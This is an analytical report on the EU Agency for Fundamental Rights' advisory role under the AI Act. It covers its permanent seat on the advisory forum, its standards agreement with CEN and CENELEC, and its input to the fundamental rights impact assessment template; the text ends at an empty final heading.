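# The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in the governance of the AI Act

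## What the law gives FRA: a permanent seat and an advisory voice

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is an independent research and advisory body in Vienna. Its work is based on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which binds the EU institutions, and binds member states when they implement EU law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in fields such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and sets rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 67 makes FRA one of five permanent members of the advisory forum, a body of stakeholders that advises the European Commission and the representatives of the member states on how to apply the Act.

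Article 1 of the Act lists a high level of protection for fundamental rights among its purposes, and FRA is the only EU body that works solely on fundamental rights. Even so, the EU legislature gave it an advisory seat and no power to enforce any part of the Act. This is consistent with the advisory role FRA has had since its creation.

### FRA and its founding regulation

The Council of the EU, in which the governments of the member states sit, created FRA through Regulation (EC) No 168/2007. The agency opened on 1 March 2007 and replaced a smaller centre in Vienna that had monitored racism and xenophobia since 1997. Molnár, in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026), recounts the negotiations. The treaties contained no general EU competence for fundamental rights, so the governments had to agree unanimously, and not everyone involved wanted a strong body. (Molnár is a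 senior legal researcher at FRA and writes in his own name.)

Under the regulation, FRA collects data, runs surveys, carries out legal and social research, advises EU institutions and member states on implementing EU law, and informs the public about rights. The Council amended the regulation in April 2022 through Regulation (EU) 2022/555. The amendment expressly added police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters to FRA's remit, which matters for AI because law enforcement and the courts are two of the AI Act's high-risk fields. It also ended the five-year frameworks that the Council had used to set FRA's areas of work. FRA now plans its work through a yearly programming document.

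FRA may not rule on whether an act of an EU institution is lawful or whether a member state has breached EU law; those questions belong to the Court of Justice and the Commission. It may give an opinion on a legislative proposal only when an EU institution asks for one, and the 2022 amendment kept that condition. According to Molnár, FRA has recently got partly around it by publishing "legal position papers" on measures that the Commission has not yet formally proposed. It had produced two by mid-2026, both on migration. FRA can also publish research and thematic opinions on its own initiative, so it can give its views on AI outside the advisory forum.

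FRA also cannot take up individual cases, including complaints from people who believe an AI system has discriminated against them. In August 2011 a complainant asked it for help with what he described as discrimination, xenophobia and the lack of an independent justice system in France. FRA replied that it had no power over individual complaints and sent him information on other bodies. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU bodies. In January 2012 the Ombudsman concluded that FRA had answered correctly, since Regulation 168/2007 gives it no such power.

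Molnár compares FRA with national human rights institutions, the independent public bodies that many states have set up under the United Nations' Paris Principles of 1993. Scholars sort these institutions into four models: the advisory committee, the institute, the ombudsman and the commission. FRA combines the first two. It gives advice and does research, but it does not handle complaints, adjudicate or monitor compliance as a treaty body does. Some commentators he cites go further and see FRA as an ordinary technocratic EU agency that reflects little of the Paris Principles. Molnár writes from inside the agency, so his verdict that it has become a "centre of excellence" deserves some caution, though his account of its limits agrees with the regulation and with the Ombudsman's decision. He also reports that FRA has some 110 staff and had a budget of about 26.6 million euros in 2025, which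 makes it small compared with the EU's border, asylum and police agencies.

The EU legislature had given FRA advisory seats before the AI Act. The agency belongs to the consultative forums on fundamental rights at Frontex (the EU's border agency) and the EU Agency for Asylum, and to a guidance board for the EU's travel authorisation system.

### Who decides and who advises under the AI Act

The AI Office and market surveillance authorities make the binding decisions. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that implements the AI Act and enforces some of it. It has no separate legal existence, because the consolidated Act defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems built on them, and it can inspect premises and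 impose fines. Market surveillance authorities, which are usually national, check most other AI systems and can order corrections. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, does this work for the AI those institutions use.

Three other bodies have an advisory role. The AI Board has one representative per member state and coordinates the Act's application across the Union. The scientific panel consists of independent experts who support the AI Office, mainly on general-purpose models, and can alert it to a suspected risk without waiting for a request. The advisory forum provides the views of industry, civil society, academia and the five permanent members.

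The Board's advice carries more weight than the forum's. On several matters, such as guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Article 67 sets no such requirement for the forum's opinions. The Board may also issue opinions on its own initiative, whereas Article 67 mentions only opinions that the forum writes on request.

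The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament and Council regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act to simplify compliance and expand the AI Office's supervisory powers. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Commission appointed the forum's first members in June 2026. Because of the delay, most of their two-year term will pass before any high-risk duty applies. During that time the Commission will still be preparing guidelines and requesting standards, so it can receive outside advice before those texts are final.

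### Article 67, paragraph by paragraph

The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 67* page. Under paragraph 1, the forum's purpose is to provide technical expertise, advise the Board and the Commission, and contribute to their tasks under the Act. The wording covers the whole regulation, so FRA can raise a rights question about any part of it, including the parts on general-purpose models.

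Under paragraphs 2 and 3, the Commission chooses the appointed members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI. It must balance commercial with non-commercial interests and, among commercial interests, small and medium-sized firms with larger ones. The criteria do not mention fundamental rights expertise. A civil society organisation with such expertise may well be appointed, but of the members Article 67 names, only FRA has a general mandate for rights.

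Under paragraph 4, members serve for two years, with a possible extension of "up to no more than four years". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), this means one renewal and a maximum of four years in total. Read literally, the wording might also allow four years on top of the first two.

Paragraph 5 names the permanent members as FRA, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). The standards organisations are included because much of the Act depends on harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited these technical standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. FRA therefore sits alongside the organisations that turn legal requirements, some of them about rights, into technical ones.

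Under paragraph 6, the forum draws up its own rules of procedure and elects two co-chairs from among its members for two-year terms, renewable once. The paragraph does not bar permanent members such as FRA from standing. Article 67 contains no rule on voting, so how much weight FRA's view carries in a joint opinion depends on the rules of procedure. Paragraph 7 requires the forum to meet at least twice a year and lets it invite outside experts.

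Under paragraph 8, when the Board or the Commission asks for advice, the forum may respond with an opinion, a recommendation or another written text. The bodies that receive the advice therefore also control, at least formally, when it is given. FRA already faced a similar condition in the legislative process, where it waits for an institution to ask. Paragraph 9 allows the forum to set up standing or temporary sub-groups on specific questions. Paragraph 10 requires it to publish an annual report on its activities, which is the only document about the forum's work that the Act guarantees to outsiders.

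Articles 40 and 41 give the forum one firmer entitlement. As artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, the Commission must consult it when preparing a request for standards and when drafting common specifications, the technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if suitable standards are lacking. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended Article 40 to require the Commission to ask the standards organisations for further work that helps companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, which should lead to at least one more consultation. However, the right to be consulted belongs to the forum as a whole, and FRA is only one of its many members.

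Because its seat is permanent, FRA did not have to apply, while more than 700 applicants competed for places. The seat does not expire, so the Commission cannot end it by declining to reappoint the agency. Only an amendment to the Act could do that. FRA's staff could count on the seat early. *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework for artificial intelligence* (Kolman, 2025), a set of FRA slides from June 2025, listed the agency as a permanent member a year before the Commission appointed the others. A secure seat should also make it easier for FRA to say unwelcome things, since it needs nobody's goodwill to keep it.

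FRA's permanent seat does not give it the power to decide, a veto or a right to have its advice followed. Article 67 does not require the Commission to answer the forum's opinions or explain why it departs from them. FRA has no more say over the agenda than an appointed member, no guaranteed place in a sub-group, and no access through the forum to the files of companies or authorities. Article 77 provides access to such documents, but only for national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

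### The contrast with the European Data Protection Supervisor

The EDPS has a stronger position. Article 65 makes it an observer on the AI Board, so it has a right to attend whenever the member states meet there to discuss how to apply the Act. It has no vote, and neither does the AI Office, which attends the meetings and provides the secretariat.

FRA can attend meetings of the Board or its sub-groups only if the Board invites it, which Article 65 allows in two ways. The Board may invite other national and EU authorities, bodies or experts to its meetings, case by case, where the subject is relevant to them. It may also invite representatives of the advisory forum to its sub-groups, or to particular sub-group meetings, as observers. FRA qualifies for the first as an EU body and for the second as a member of the forum.

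The EDPS and FRA are treated differently because their functions differ. The EDPS is the market surveillance authority for the EU institutions and may run its own regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers test new AI systems under an authority's supervision. When the European Parliament and Council rewrote the sandbox rules in 2026, they listed the EDPS with the national authorities and the AI Office as bodies that cooperate within the Board. FRA supervises nobody under the AI Act, so it has no cases to coordinate. The legislature tied the observer's seat to supervisory powers, though arguably FRA's expertise might also have justified one, since the Board discusses questions of rights on which FRA knows more than most of those present.

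### How FRA came by the seat

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 provided for a Board made up of the national supervisory authorities and the EDPS, chaired by the Commission. It included no advisory forum and no named place for FRA, which could have taken part only if the Board invited it as an outside expert or observer.

Parliament proposed a different arrangement, with an independent AI Office that had legal personality. It adopted this negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. According to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the member states would have steered the office through a management board, on which the Commission, the EDPS, FRA and ENISA would also have sat. FRA would have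 had no vote, because only the representatives of the national authorities could vote on the board. Stakeholders would have had a separate advisory forum.

The office Parliament proposed was itself partly advisory, so FRA's loss is easy to overstate. In the amendments in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), the office issues non-binding guidance on how to measure the accuracy of AI systems, and the Commission consults it before changing the content of the declaration in which providers certify compliance. Still, the office's management board would have set priorities, and FRA would have observed this from within the board, on the same footing as the EDPS.

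In the final text of 2024, the AI Office is part of the Commission and has no such management board. Only the member states are full members of the Board. The EDPS, a full member in the 2021 proposal, became an observer, and FRA and ENISA moved to the advisory forum as permanent members. FRA thus gained a guaranteed seat that the Commission's proposal had not given it, but one that is a step further from the decisions than Parliament's position would have placed it.

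The Digital Omnibus left Articles 65 and 67 as the legislature adopted them in 2024. Its amendments go from Article 64, on the AI Office, directly to Article 69, on the scientific panel's experts. FRA is therefore still entitled to a seat on the advisory forum, a voice in the forum's work, and a share in the forum's right to be consulted on standards. Its influence depends on conduct that the Act does not prescribe, above all how often the Commission and the Board ask the forum for advice and whether their drafts change after FRA has commented.

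## The record of the advisory forum and of FRA's work on standards

The advisory forum met twice in 2026, the legal minimum. The Commission's public accounts of the forum do not show what FRA contributed. In January 2026, before the forum existed, FRA signed an agreement on AI standards with CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that are now also forum members. The agreement gives FRA a second way to contribute, by working with the people who draft the standards, although it probably has no vote in the drafting.

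### From the call for members to the first meeting

The Commission invited applications on 17 July 2025, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025), and closed the call on 14 September. Members would serve unpaid, and the Commission aimed to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, regions and genders, as CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* reported.

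By late April 2026 the advisory forum had not met, and the Commission had announced neither its members nor a first meeting. On 29 April, 30 organisations and five individuals protested in a letter to the head of the AI Office (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency surrounding the establishment*). The signatories, who included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the European Disability Forum, wrote that they had asked the AI Office several times for a timeline and had not received enough information. FRA did not sign, though the delay also affected it as a permanent member of the forum.

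The Commission appointed the forum and the 60 experts of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It chose 174 forum members from more than 700 applications. FRA (2026) describes the 174 as non-permanent members who sit alongside the five permanent ones, which makes 179 in total.

The first meeting took place online on 19 June. The fullest account of its agenda is in the *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), published by the Advertising Information Group, a trade group. Members discussed their working arrangements and priorities. The Commission presented a draft code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, and asked for first reactions on standardisation and on draft guidance for classifying high-risk AI systems. The guidance matters a good deal for fundamental rights, because the Act's strictest duties apply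 only to systems that count as high-risk. FRA could therefore comment on it at the first meeting, but did not say in its own notice, written beforehand, what it planned to raise.

### The dispute over the delay

The signatories of the April letter called the forum the only formal mechanism for involving different kinds of stakeholders in the Act's implementation. Without it, they argued, the AI Office and the AI Board were settling questions about prohibited practices, high-risk classification and fundamental rights duties largely between themselves. The signatories welcomed the ad hoc consultations through which outsiders could still contribute. But contributing effectively took contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how the EU institutions work, which groups representing the people most affected by AI often lack.

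They also regretted that the forum had not been able to advise on changes to the Act itself. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, made this point more sharply in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). It said that discussion of the Digital Omnibus had been limited to "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. In June, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by EDRi and eight other organisations, accused the Commission of not making proper use of the forum.

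The dates support the complaint about timing, since Parliament and the Council agreed on the final text of the Omnibus on 7 May 2026, more than three weeks before the forum had any members. The legal complaint is weaker, because Article 67 makes the forum an adviser on applying the Act and does not oblige the Commission to consult the forum before proposing amendments. A fairer criticism is that the Commission could have appointed the members sooner and consulted them anyway.

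On its page about the forum, the European Commission calls it a "general advisory body" that supports implementation and enforcement, with expertise on matters such as standardisation. It expects members to attend plenary meetings, work in thematic subgroups and write opinions on request. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the April letter and now has a member in the forum, expects more of the forum, writing in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that it is meant to keep governments and corporations accountable. The Commission's description is closer to the text of Article 67, which gives the forum no means of holding anyone to account.

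ECNL also objects to the forum's composition. It counts 36 of the 174 appointed members, about a fifth, as representatives of organisations registered as non-profit, and argues that this falls short of the balance the Act requires. The figure is only a rough guide to how many members will argue for fundamental rights, because academics may also do so and non-profit organisations can represent other interests. Even so, FRA probably cannot count on a majority for its views if the forum votes.

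### The second meeting

The forum met again on 16 November 2026, in Brussels and online. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial side. She works on protecting fundamental rights when EU technology law is applied, and her organisation had signed the April letter. Catarina Nunes Santos represents the commercial side. She is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells an AI platform for predictive analytics.

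One co-chair's professional concerns thus overlap with FRA's. FRA is also less likely ever to hold one of the two posts itself, because they are split between the commercial and non-commercial sides and an EU agency does not fit easily on either.

Members also adopted the rules of procedure, which set out how the forum takes decisions. ECNL had sent the Commission recommendations for these rules on behalf of a group of human rights organisations and researchers, and in July it had named voting and the make-up of working groups as the main open questions. In its report of the meeting, the Commission does not explain how the rules settle either question. Both matter to FRA because they determine whether a minority can record a separate view and who writes the first draft of an opinion.

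Much of the programme consisted of briefings. The AI Office reported on its enforcement and its work on innovation, child protection and cybersecurity, and there was a discussion of recent advances in AI and of incidents. The chair of the AI Board and the chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel explained what their bodies do. The AI Office then presented possible subjects for the forum's advice. Members met in breakout groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots that people use for company or emotional support) or AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), and the groups reported their conclusions to the full meeting.

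Both subjects fall within FRA's field. AI companions raise questions about privacy and children's rights, and AI agents raise questions about who is responsible for decisions that no person made. The Commission's report does not mention FRA, so it is unclear which group the agency joined or what it argued. The AI Office proposed both subjects, and if it follows up with formal requests, the forum's first opinions will address questions the Commission chose.

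### One seat among 179

In a body of this size, FRA can do little by speaking in plenary. If every member spoke for two minutes, a single round would take almost six hours. Most of the work will probably happen in subgroups, where a few people draft a text that the others then amend. FRA has some advantages there because it can bring its own survey data and legal research, and it has paid staff, whereas the appointed members are unpaid. FRA will also remain after the appointed members' terms end, and by then it may know the history of each file better than most other members.

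These advantages depend on FRA choosing its subjects carefully, because an agency of its size cannot follow every subgroup. It may achieve more by agreeing a position in advance with the civil society members and with academics who share its concerns, though as an EU body it has to keep some distance from campaigning organisations.

### From a request to a harmonised standard

The standards organisations are members of the forum because the AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. For example, the Act requires a provider to manage risks to fundamental rights, and a standard can specify which risks to look for, how to test for them and what to record. Standards can therefore contain decisions about rights, although few people outside the industry read them.

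Under the 2012 Standardisation Regulation, the Commission can ask CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to write standards in support of EU law, as EUbusiness explains. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Files notes that the request also focused specifically on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

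CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). According to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee's remit is to serve European market and societal needs and to underpin EU legislation and values. Its experts draft the standards and may adopt international ones where they fit. The drafts then go out for public comment and normally to a formal vote, in which only the national standards bodies take part.

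Drafting has taken longer than planned. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. FRA signed its agreement three months later, so it probably did not belong to that group at the start.

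After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act's requirements. The Commission submits the standard's reference to the Official Journal only if it is satisfied, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It can therefore reject a standard that treats fundamental rights too lightly, but doing so at that stage would waste months or years of work.

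Articles 40 and 41 require the Commission to consult the forum when it prepares a standardisation request and when it drafts common specifications. One ground for adopting these specifications is that existing standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns, a judgement FRA is well placed to inform. Neither article gives the forum a role while the standards organisations are writing the standards or when the Commission reviews them.

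The forum also came too late to be consulted on the most important standardisation request, which the Commission made three years before appointing the forum's members and had amended by October 2025. The duty to consult the forum will therefore apply mainly to later requests.

### FRA's agreement with CEN and CENELEC

FRA's agreement covers the drafting stage, which Articles 40 and 41 leave out. CEN and CENELEC (2026) announced the memorandum of understanding on 19 January 2026. It allows FRA to join discussions and submit contributions in JTC 21, and to advise on fundamental rights in the standards that support the AI Act. It runs for an initial three years, with annual reviews. In its own statement, FRA said it would contribute its research findings and expertise on fundamental rights.

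The announcement does not specify FRA's rights in the committee, but CEN and CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021) sets out general rules for such cases. EU agencies fall into the category "European Institutional Stakeholder". Their representatives attend technical committees as observers without a vote, and join working groups as experts. They may attend the technical boards, which supervise the committees, only by invitation. Each agreement settles which documents and meetings the agency can access. If the memorandum follows this pattern, FRA's best opportunity to influence standards is in the working groups, where its staff can propose wording while a standard is still being drafted.

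Some private organisations have firmer rights. The European associations for consumers, workers and the environment may take part in any technical committee, appeal against decisions on work they contributed to, and file a formal "Opinion" on a draft. CENELEC states that an Opinion does not affect the outcome of the vote, but its technical board receives a register of Opinions at each meeting, and the association learns what follow-up its Opinion received. The general rules give EU agencies none of these rights, so unless the memorandum adds some, a consumer association has more ways than FRA to record an objection.

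The national standards bodies make the final decision by vote, so CEN and CENELEC advise organisations that cooperate with them to have their members work through these bodies as well. This advice suits an industry federation with a member in every country, but FRA has no such members.

Before FRA joined JTC 21, outsiders had questioned who takes part in the committee. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant preparing a report on AI standardisation sent the Commission written questions in December 2024. The Commission replied on 8 January 2025 and met two of the complainant's representatives a week later to discuss the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the committee's experts. FRA brings expertise in fundamental rights, but its participation does not make the committee's discussions easier for the public to follow.

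ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, had links to European work on AI standards well before FRA did. Slides by CEN and CENELEC (2021) listed it among the bodies with links to their AI work, and ENISA had earlier announced a cooperation agreement with both organisations on cybersecurity standards. Cybersecurity is one of the ten subjects of the 2023 request, so ENISA's expertise matches a particular set of requirements, while FRA's concerns relate to nearly all the requirements. ETSI, the third standards organisation, contributes experience from telecommunications and did not receive that request.

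FRA's seat on the forum is more secure than its memorandum and covers the whole Act. The memorandum is narrower and could lapse in January 2029, but it brings FRA closer to the wording that companies will follow. The two could also reinforce each other, since what FRA's experts learn in JTC 21 would help the forum advise on the next request, as far as the committee's confidentiality rules allow.

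The announcements so far establish only that FRA has access to both bodies, not whether anything it said changed a draft. Comparing successive versions of a standard with FRA's comments could show that, as could a forum opinion followed by a revised Commission text. The forum's first annual report may at least show which requests the forum received and how it answered them.

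## Research and drafting: FRA's advice to the AI Office on impact assessments

The Commission's accounts of the advisory forum do not show what FRA contributed there. However, the AI Office developed a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment with input from FRA, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Some organisations must carry out this assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. The Commission published the draft on 16 November 2026, the day of the forum's second meeting, but the cooperation began before the forum had any members. FRA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026) records work on the template during 2025.

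FRA has also given public advice on these assessments. Its interview study *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes opinions on what the template should contain, so the agency's advice can be compared with the draft.

### Who must assess, and what

Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty to assess impacts falls mainly on public bodies, and on private entities that provide public services, when they use a system that Annex III lists as high-risk. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. FRA also lists deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and those that use it to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A private company that screens job applicants with AI therefore usually does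 not have to make the assessment, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system and state how long and how often it will do so. It must identify the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also set out what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to explain how it will reduce a risk beforehand, although FRA considers this an essential part of the assessment. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, Parliament's version of June 2023 went further, requiring detailed mitigation plans and an account of the likely harm to marginalised people and vulnerable groups.

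The deployer must finish the assessment before it starts using the system, and update it if any of these elements changes. It may rely on an earlier assessment, either its own or the provider's. It then notifies the market surveillance authority by submitting the completed template, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before use begins. A summary of the findings goes into a public EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The public will therefore know least about some of the uses with the most serious consequences for individuals.

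Many deployers will already have made a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The original Article 27 provided only that the fundamental rights impact assessment "shall complement" the older one. The wording that followed the Digital Omnibus, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, allows the deployer to refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy parts of it into the new one. The amended paragraph 5 in euaiact.com's *Article 27* requires the template to leave room for this. The change saves duplicate work, but it could also lead deployers to treat the data protection assessment as most of the job, and FRA's interviews suggest that they are inclined to do so.

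The Omnibus moved the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### What FRA learned from 38 interviews

The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 and covered AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviewees worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both. The other 12 were experts, such as academics and staff of civil society organisations. Ten interviews covered asylum, nine public benefits, seven employment, six education and six law enforcement. FRA also collected the views of 18 members of the public.

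None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Many knew that AI systems can discriminate, which FRA regards as progress since its 2020 study *Getting the Future Right*. However, this knowledge did not necessarily change what they did. One deployer in employment measured its system's bias by age and gender, but the results led to no new process or policy.

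Interviewees knew much less about the rights specific to their own fields. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right of defence. A provider of a system that detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, although it later acknowledged that the evidence might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the system fails to recognise a dialect, the authorities will presume that the applicant is lying.

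Interviewees relied heavily on human review as a safeguard. Some argued that their system was not high-risk because a person made the final decision. An interviewee in public benefits was less sure, since the reviewer might simply press the button and accept the AI's suggestion. FRA warns of this tendency, known as automation bias, and concludes that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard. Article 27 requires deployers to describe their human oversight, but if the template asks only for a description, a deployer could report that a caseworker signs off every decision and not consider whether the caseworker has the time or information to disagree with the system.

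Interviewees in every area except law enforcement wanted guidance on assessing fundamental rights, and several asked for a template, questionnaire or checklist. Those in law enforcement disagreed about whether such an assessment was necessary. In employment, the main difficulty was measuring bias. There are many metrics, and as one deployer put it, "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". Reducing bias on one ground can also affect bias on another. A company also needs sensitive data to look for ethnic bias, and applicants may refuse to disclose it. A questionnaire that reminds deployers to look for bias would still leave them to decide which measure of fairness to use.

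### The limits of the interviews

A study of this size cannot show how common these practices are, and FRA does not claim that its interviewees are representative. Excluding interviews with experts, FRA conducted five interviews in education, four in employment and three in law enforcement. Its finding that providers and deployers in law enforcement overlooked the presumption of innocence is therefore based on three interviews.

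FRA also had trouble finding people willing to talk, partly, it says, because of a lack of trust while the law was still uncertain. Organisations that agreed may have been more confident about their practices than those that declined. If so, practices overall would be worse than the study suggests, but this cannot be determined from the study. Because FRA promised anonymity, it withheld details of the systems, so outsiders cannot check what the interviewees said about them.

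The interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied and before a template existed, so they provide a baseline but cannot show how the Act changed organisations' behaviour. FRA also did not test whether a template leads to better assessments.

The central finding, that organisations know little about rights other than data protection and non-discrimination, is better supported. It recurred in all five areas and largely agrees with FRA's 2020 study. FRA also cites a Dutch pilot of a similar assessment, in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to carry it out. This evidence is enough to justify practical guidance, even if nobody knows exactly how many deployers need it.

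### FRA's advice on the template and on simplification

FRA wants the template and the standards on providers' risk management to cover three groups of rights: privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to an effective remedy. It wants accompanying guidance to cover other rights. FRA asks for guidance tailored to each high-risk area, with practical examples of how a system might affect a particular right. This would address the gap found in the interviews, since a school following a general questionnaire may never consider the right to education.

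FRA also proposes a minimum procedure in four steps. First, the deployer describes the system, its purpose and the data behind it. Second, it identifies the people the system may affect, with attention to vulnerable groups. For a tool that transcribes conversations with benefit applicants, these would include people with a disability that affects their voice, because an interviewee warned that transcription may be less accurate for them. Third, the deployer considers each relevant right, looks for ways to prevent or reduce harm, and judges how severe and how likely the remaining impact is.

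Finally, the deployer decides whether it needs to interfere with these rights and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. As part of this decision, it compares the system with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. This step goes beyond the list in Article 27. A deployer that takes it seriously may conclude that it should not use the system.

FRA argues that any change to simplify the Act should rest on evidence and on the experience of those who apply it, and must not lower existing protection. It suggests that practical guidance may simplify matters better than new legislation so soon after the Act's adoption. FRA (2025) notes in the study's press release that it finished the interviews and the text before the Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and that the findings do not directly address the proposal. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simplification,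 "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

The legislature later followed this advice only in part. The Omnibus now allows deployers to refer to their data protection assessment, as FRA had recommended. But it also postponed the high-risk duties by more than a year, although FRA had called for timely implementation.

### The draft template compared with FRA's advice

The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and contains questions for the deployer on each element. An explanatory notice covers who must make an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers will have to use the template once the AI Office has finalised it. The European Commission plans to offer it as an automated tool on its AI Act information platform.

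Anyone may comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may choose among them to balance areas of use, types and sizes of deployer, and member states. The trial could supply some of the evidence that FRA's interviews could not, by showing whether people without legal training can answer the questions.

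The table sets FRA's main recommendations beside the Commission's description of the draft.

| FRA's advice | The draft, as the Commission describes it |
|---|---|
| Give deployers practical questions to work through | Included |
| Explain the duty in accompanying guidance | Included, at least on who must assess, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's |
| Let deployers refer to their data protection assessment | Not mentioned, but the amended Act requires it |
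| Always cover privacy, equality and effective remedies | Not mentioned; Article 27(1) does not list particular rights |
| Tailor guidance to each high-risk area, with examples | Not mentioned, though the trial should cover different areas |
| Involve affected people and independent experts | Not mentioned |
| Decide at the end whether the use is necessary and proportionate | Not mentioned; Article 27(1) does not require it |
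| Draw on the experience of those who apply the Act | Included, through the consultation and the trial |

The Commission's description most clearly matches FRA's advice on the form of the template and the process for finishing it. Article 27(5) already required a questionnaire, so that feature cannot be credited to FRA. The description does not mention the recommendations that would most change how deployers assess their systems, which concern particular rights, examples for each area and the final decision on proportionality. The template's questions may still cover some of these points. Involving affected people is a weaker case, because Recital 96 provides only that deployers "could" do so where appropriate, and a template that made this compulsory would go further than the law.

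Even a close match would not prove that FRA caused it, because others gave similar advice. In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public on the template and to develop guidance on the assessments. The Commission has since held the consultation and begun work on the guidance. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out key elements for a model template. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) provides a method for EU-funded researchers, which the Commission published with a notice that it is not official guidance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, includes a questionnaire for public authorities.

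FRA was already helping the AI Office with the template when it published its opinions, so those opinions may partly reflect what the two had discussed. The Commission's acknowledgement is therefore better evidence of FRA's role than any resemblance between the texts. It shows that FRA contributed, but not which questions FRA proposed or whether the AI Office rejected any of its suggestions.

### High-risk classification and the AI Board's subgroups

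A deployer needs the template only if its system counts as high-risk, and that depends first on the provider. Article 6(3) lets a provider exclude a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". FRA calls this exception the "filter". In FRA's interviews, a provider of a system that assesses children's reading ability thought the filter applied. People also sometimes classified the same system differently. If a provider applies the filter too generously, a school or benefits office may never have to make a fundamental rights assessment.

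FRA therefore asked the Commission and the AI Board to interpret the filter narrowly in their guidelines on classification. It had some access to both because it took part in the Board's subgroups on high-risk AI in 2025. FRA's summary of its activities that year does not describe what FRA said in the subgroups or mention any input to guidelines under the AI Act. It does record FRA's input to guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

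The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that the draft reflects input from stakeholders and from member states through the Board. FRA could have influenced the draft through the subgroups, or through member states that shared its concerns, but there is no public record that it did. The Commission has, however, named FRA as a contributor to the template.

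### Did FRA shape Article 27 itself?

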